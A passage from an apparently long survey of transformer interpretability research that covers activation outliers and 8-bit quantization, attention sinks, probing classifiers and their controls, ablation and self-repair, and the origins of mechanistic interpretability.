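Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied the problem in models with up to 175 billion parameters. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a passage of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. Zeroing the outlier dimensions in such models raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. An independent group had thus reproduced the central result of *BERT Busters* in much larger models.

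Their method first gives each token's vector and each column of the weight matrix its own multiplier. That isn't enough, because most tokens have outliers and each one spoils its own vector. So the method also separates out every dimension that contains a value larger than 6.0 in magnitude. If O is the set of those dimensions, the product of activations X and weights W becomes

XW ≈ Σ(h in O) XₕWₕ + S · Σ(h not in O) X̂ₕŴₕ

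The first sum uses 16-bit numbers, and the second uses 8-bit integers, marked with hats. S converts the result of the second sum back to the original scale. In the example above, the 60 would go into the first sum, and the other three numbers would keep their precision. More than 99.9% of values stay in 8 bits.

The effect shows in perplexity on web text:

| Method | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
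|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one multiplier per matrix | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, separate multipliers | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

On four further tests, Dettmers and colleagues found that LLM.int8() kept the accuracy of 16-bit models up to 175 billion parameters, while the accuracy of 8-bit arithmetic without the separation fell to chance. LLM.int8() roughly halved memory use, which let a 175-billion-parameter model run on eight consumer graphics cards, but it could slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

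The paper is also known for reporting that outliers emerge suddenly. The share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the same data form a smooth curve when plotted against perplexity instead of size, so the jump is weak evidence that other models would have a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters.

### How outliers and attention sinks are connected

In one example, Puccetti and colleagues found that zeroing the outlier dimensions removed the vertical stripes from BERT's attention maps. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed an explanation for why such attention and outliers develop together. They found that over 97% of the outliers in the last layers of a fine-tuned BERT occurred at [SEP], periods and commas, which attention heads attend to when they add almost nothing to a token's representation.

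For a head to do this, the score of [SEP] must far exceed the others. If there are 127 other tokens with equal scores, [SEP] needs a score about 9.4 higher than theirs to get 99% of the weight, and about 14.1 higher to get 99.99%. No finite gap brings the other weights to exactly zero, so training can keep widening the gap. LayerNorm is applied between the fully connected network and the next layer's attention, and it shrinks large values, so the network has to produce enormous ones to maintain a wide gap.

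If this is right, letting heads reach exact zeros should remove the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this with a clipped softmax, which stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

Here γ and ζ are fixed settings, unrelated to LayerNorm's γⱼ. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, any attention weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. In BERT-base, the largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and perplexity after 8-bit conversion fell from 1,294 to 4.55, almost the same as at full precision. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in BERT, because the team changed the supposed cause and the outliers nearly vanished. A drawback is that a head spreading its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give each a weight below 0.01, so all the weights would become zero and the head would output nothing.

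In 2024, Sun and colleagues described *massive activations* in large language models, which are extremely large values in specific dimensions at a few tokens, typically those that serve as attention sinks. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, distinguish these from *residual sinks*, dimensions with large values at nearly every token. Dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B shows both patterns, with high values at most tokens and a value above 1,000 at the first. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned sink terms, shows no massive activations but still has residual sinks, so removing attention sinks does not remove every outlier.

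This complicates comparisons with BERT. Qiu and colleagues treat BERT's outliers largely as massive activations, which fits the outliers' concentration at [SEP] and punctuation. But Kovaleva and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions had abnormally large values for up to 95% of tokens, which looks more like a residual sink. In BERT, as in Qwen3-235B, the same dimensions may be high at every token and extreme at a few.

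### Outliers as a means of rescaling

Qiu and colleagues argue that models use both kinds of outlier to control the size of everything else. Many current models use RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so the division leaves it unchanged. The root mean square of (1, 1, 1, 19) is about 9.5, so dividing by it shrinks the three ordinary values to about 0.1. If the learned weight for the last dimension is 0.004, a value the team found in one model, the outlier that shrank the other values ends up at about 0.008 itself.

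They tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters. Capping activations at 100 made training fail. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each dimension separately cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 73. It also raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, perhaps partly because that model needed a much lower learning rate.

The more informative experiment gave models another way to rescale by adding a small learned gate after each normalization step. In a model that already had gated attention, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951, with the same training data and learning rate. This result makes it hard to accept Puccetti's conclusion that outliers come from skewed word frequencies and not from the transformer architecture. Word frequencies may influence which tokens and dimensions carry outliers, but the architecture strongly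 affects how large the outliers grow.

### Avoiding outliers during training

Developers can now limit outliers before quantization instead of working around them afterwards. Gated attention and learned sink terms deal mainly with massive activations, while Qiu's extra gates also reduce residual sinks. In a 24-billion-parameter model, those gates raised the average benchmark score from 52.71 to 54.79. With 4-bit weights and activations and a method that smooths outliers, the model scored 51.23 without the gates and 53.56 with them. The gated model lost slightly less to quantization, but it already had most of its lead before quantization. The gates slowed this kind of model by less than 3%.

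Other approaches include stronger weight decay, which discourages large parameters, and training penalties on outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that normalizing queries and keys before comparing them suppresses outliers in small models, while giving the model a separate, protected channel for its output only shrinks the outliers. These measures mostly apply to new models. Su and colleagues list lightweight ways to adapt existing models as a direction for future research.

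Outliers also still concern researchers who study models' internal vectors. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. That is far more than an equal share, but the largest dimension does not dominate the vectors the way XLNet's rogue dimension dominated cosine similarity.

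### What later papers took from *BERT Busters*

In LLM.int8(), Dettmers and colleagues cite *BERT Busters* and credit Kovaleva's group with attributing BERT's outliers to LayerNorm, although their list of earlier studies of outliers names only Luo, Timkey, Bondarenko and Wei. They do not say that *BERT Busters* inspired their method, which has a closer precedent in Bondarenko's 2021 work on mixing 8-bit and 16-bit values.

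| Paper | Use of *BERT Busters* | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Refer readers to its analysis of LayerNorm | Parallel finding |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Cite it on how outliers affect performance | Parallel finding |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021 | Do not discuss it in the main text | Parallel finding |
| Puccetti and colleagues | Repeat and extend its experiments | Documented influence, with Rogers as a shared author |
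| Dettmers and colleagues | Cite it on the role of LayerNorm | Documented but limited influence |
| Qiu and colleagues | Cite it for the harm caused by removing outliers | Documented influence on the question they ask |

*Quantizable Transformers* credits both Clark and Kovaleva with the idea that attention to [SEP] acts as a no-op. This gives the UMass Lowell group too much credit, since Clark and colleagues proposed it. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026), which uses massive activations to control language models, lists *BERT Busters* in its references, but that alone is not evidence of influence.

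The group's most distinctive contribution was to disable the same few dimensions in every layer and compare the damage with that from disabling random dimensions. Luo and colleagues had already described the outliers, and Bondarenko's team separately identified the problem they cause for quantization. Rumshisky shares credit for the disabling experiment with three co-authors, including Kovaleva and Saurabh Kulshreshtha, who contributed equally as first authors.

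## From probing classifiers to mechanistic interpretability

Removing BERT's outlier dimensions makes it perform much worse, so it clearly depends on them. Most early studies of BERT's linguistic knowledge included no such test. Researchers instead trained probing classifiers, which show whether a model's vectors contain some piece of information but not whether the model uses it. Later researchers have tried to find out which information language models use, and some of their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field with separate origins.

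### How a probe works

To find out whether BERT's vectors contain parts of speech, a researcher takes sentences in which every word has a label, runs them through the model and saves each word's vector h from one layer. BERT's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a small classifier on the saved vectors, often just

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where p holds a probability for each label, and training adjusts only W and b. With 768 numbers per vector and 45 labels, W has 34,560 entries. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences it did not see in training.

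A probe's high score means that the vector contains enough information to predict the label, but BERT may not use that information. Suppose the second number in a vector encodes whether a noun is plural, and every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe could detect plurals perfectly, yet changing the number would not change BERT's output. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) acknowledged this limitation of their own probes in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used."

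*A Primer in BERTology* quotes that sentence and adds other objections. A more complex probe may recover more information, but it is less clear how much of that information comes from BERT. Probes that look for the sentence structures linguists describe also bring in some knowledge of those structures. Different methods can also give conflicting results. RoBERTa does worse than BERT with one technique for extracting syntax trees and better with another. Most of these points came from other groups, but Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky combined them into a case for studying what BERT relies on when it makes a prediction.

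Rumshisky's group had already reported an example in 2019. Disabling either of the two FrameNet heads did not reduce accuracy, so Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned BERT "does not rely on this piece of semantic information".

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself. A control task gives each distinct word a random label, which the word keeps in every sentence. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorize them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If two probes both tag 95% of words correctly, but one scores 60% on the random labels and the other 90%, their selectivities are 35 and 5 points. The first result is better evidence about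 what the model encodes. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov instead measured the effort of extracting a property, counting both the size of the probe and the amount of data it needs.

Control tasks also have a weakness, because a high score on random labels can come partly from the model's vectors. The random labels still depend on which word is present, and the vectors usually carry that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

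Selectivity also leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how its word predictions changed. The simplest removal of this kind takes a direction w that reveals the property and subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), removing the component of h along w gives (0, 4). Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's word prediction relies on part-of-speech information, but that a high probe score does not, in general, mean that the model uses the probed property.

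The same gap appears in newer models. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with higher probe scores do better on grammar tests, as they should if probes measure knowledge that models use. They studied 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main probe reconstructs a sentence's tree of grammatical relations from its word vectors. The grammar test, BLiMP, contains pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. Probe scores explained only about 5% of the variation in test scores, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A study of 32 models could easily miss a weak relationship, but the result doesn't support treating a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability.

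Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probe results with model behaviour on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, although Mary is the nearer noun. For sentences of the second kind, a probe on Qwen3-14B picked the right person every time, but the model chose the right paraphrase in only 14 of 24 cases (58.3%), when guessing would give about 12. The perfect probe score is probably too generous, because it is the best result over all layers and several combinations of tokens. Even so, the model seems to encode more than it uses here.

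### Syntax and meaning across layers

*A Primer in BERTology* reported that BERT handles basic syntax in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. Its main source for this was Tenney's study, whose title refers to traditional language software that tags parts of speech, then works out sentence structure, then meaning.

Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight labelling tasks and located each task in two ways. One kind of probe mixes all the layers, with learned weights s_ℓ that sum to one, and Σ ℓs_ℓ gives the average layer it draws on. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If adding layer ℓ raises the score by Δ_ℓ, the expected layer is

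Σ ℓΔ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose a score starts at 80 with no context, rises to 88 with layer 1 and to 90 with layer 2, and then stays there. The expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2)/10, or 1.2.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, information about parts of speech appeared first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order is better supported than the exact layers, because for many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7 while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. This order is also an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organization, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

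Other evidence was already mixed in 2020. *A Primer in BERTology* cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which part-of-speech tagging worked best in the middle layers, and notes that the conflicting studies used different tasks. It also questions a claim by Jawahar and colleagues that semantic features sit in the higher layers, since only one of their semantic tasks peaked at the last layer. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim studied a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT. They found a similar progression but concluded that the pipeline "might not be as neat as it seems", because information for a single task was spread over several layers.

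Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, returned to the question with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They paired about 2,000 sentences with others that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, and also paired each sentence with a paraphrase. For example, they paired "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" with "A clever fox hid behind a bush" because the two share a sequence of parts of speech. Without training probes, they then measured how well the nearest neighbours of paired sentences matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

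When word order was preserved, similarity between sentences with the same structure stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly fell only at the very end. The team also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same structure, or of translations with the same meaning, and used the formula above to project out that average. Removing the meaning average hardly affected syntactic similarity, while removing the syntax average had a stronger effect on semantic similarity.

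Acevedo and colleagues say they "partially confirm" the pipeline. Meaning does become clearest after the early layers, but syntax does not fade there. This appears to reverse one of Tenney's findings, that BERT concentrates syntax in a few layers and spreads meaning widely. The difference may come from defining syntax as a sequence of parts of speech, which is largely visible in the words themselves. Tenney's probes got 89% of part-of-speech tags right before BERT had added any context, so a steady syntactic signal across layers is unsurprising. The broad tendency has held up in a much larger model, but the evidence for a strict sequence of stages is weak.

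### Duplicated information

Ablation shows more directly than probing whether a model uses a piece of information, but it can miss information that the model stores twice. If attention heads A and B both carry a signal that a task requires, accuracy might be 90% with both heads, 90% with either one removed, and 60% with both removed. Removing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters.

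The FrameNet result has this weakness. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two heads separately and report no test that targeted both together, so another head may have supplied the same information. GLUE may also not require these relations. The data support the narrower conclusion that BERT can do these tasks when either head's learned pattern is removed. *A Primer in BERTology* repeats the stronger inference that BERT does not use the knowledge, but a few paragraphs later warns that conclusions from ablation are "problematic if the same information is duplicated elsewhere in the network".

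The warning fits the group's pruning results, in which the parts of BERT that pruning rejected worked fairly well after retraining. But it is hard to act on, because BERT-base has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers can't test every combination, so they need some idea of which heads work together.

The problem also affects ablations of vectors. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". In the earlier example, removal turned (3, 4) into (0, 4). If the second number also reveals the property, both a newly trained probe and the rest of the model could still detect it.

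Language model researchers now use the term "backup head" for a head that takes over when another is disabled, and "self-repair" for the general effect. The survey warned only about copies that are already present, while self-repair involves components that change their behaviour after damage. In both cases, a small drop in performance after a component is disabled can understate what it normally does. This resemblance alone would make self-repair a parallel finding, not a documented influence of the survey.

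### Induction heads and two research communities

Kovaleva and colleagues classified heads one at a time by the shape of their attention maps. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a behaviour that depends on heads working together. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict that B comes next. One head records, at each position, which token came just before. At the final A, a second head, called an induction head, uses this record to attend to an earlier token that followed an A. That token is B, so the head raises the probability of B as the next token. In the 2019 classification, the first head would be diagonal, like any other head that attends to a neighbouring token, while the 2022 account also explains what that attention is for.

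Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe this work as moving beyond earlier efforts to characterize individual heads, citing the UMass Lowell study as the example. They consider the goals and methods of the newer research on language models "a direct continuation of the existing field". This judgment is about the content of the work and does not establish that the Anthropic researchers started from the BERT papers.

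Chris Olah coined the term mechanistic interpretability while studying vision models, to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. Between March 2020 and April 2021, he and other OpenAI researchers published a series of articles on circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a behaviour. Some of them then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models.

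The newer community described its aims differently from the BERT studies. Olah's first article set out to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic defined the field as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. This is more ambitious than showing that a vector contains a part of speech, because it requires explaining the steps that produce the output. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in a 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its "culture", its "research taste" and its approach to evidence.

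Researchers from the older field doubted that the methods were new. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often started with papers from 2021 or 2022, and so left out most work on BERT.

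The separation also had social causes. Many newcomers came from outside language research and worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers that the older community seldom read. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe a similar clash, in which the newer group defended its detailed explanations by arguing that they gave deeper insight into model behaviour.

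There is a strong case that mechanistic interpretability continued the methods of earlier work, but the evidence better supports a separate origin. The definition of "mechanistic" does not settle the question, because Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four uses of the word. The strictest common definition requires a causal explanation of a model's internal steps. Kovaleva's attention maps do not provide one, and her head-disabling test intervenes in the model without explaining how the model works. Some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output, which even the account of induction heads does not provide.

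The older field did not have a single starting point either. In *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 160 works. They credit a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Manning, which recovered partial syntax trees from BERT's vectors, with helping to spark this research. They also cite *A Primer in BERTology* as an earlier, more general survey.

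### Probes in current research

Probing is widely used again, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, still presents Hewitt and Liang's controls as a baseline for judging probe accuracy.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama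 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The objection that a model may not use the information a probe detects matters less when the probe is meant for monitoring. Such a probe is useful if it reliably warns of harmful behaviour, including in new situations.
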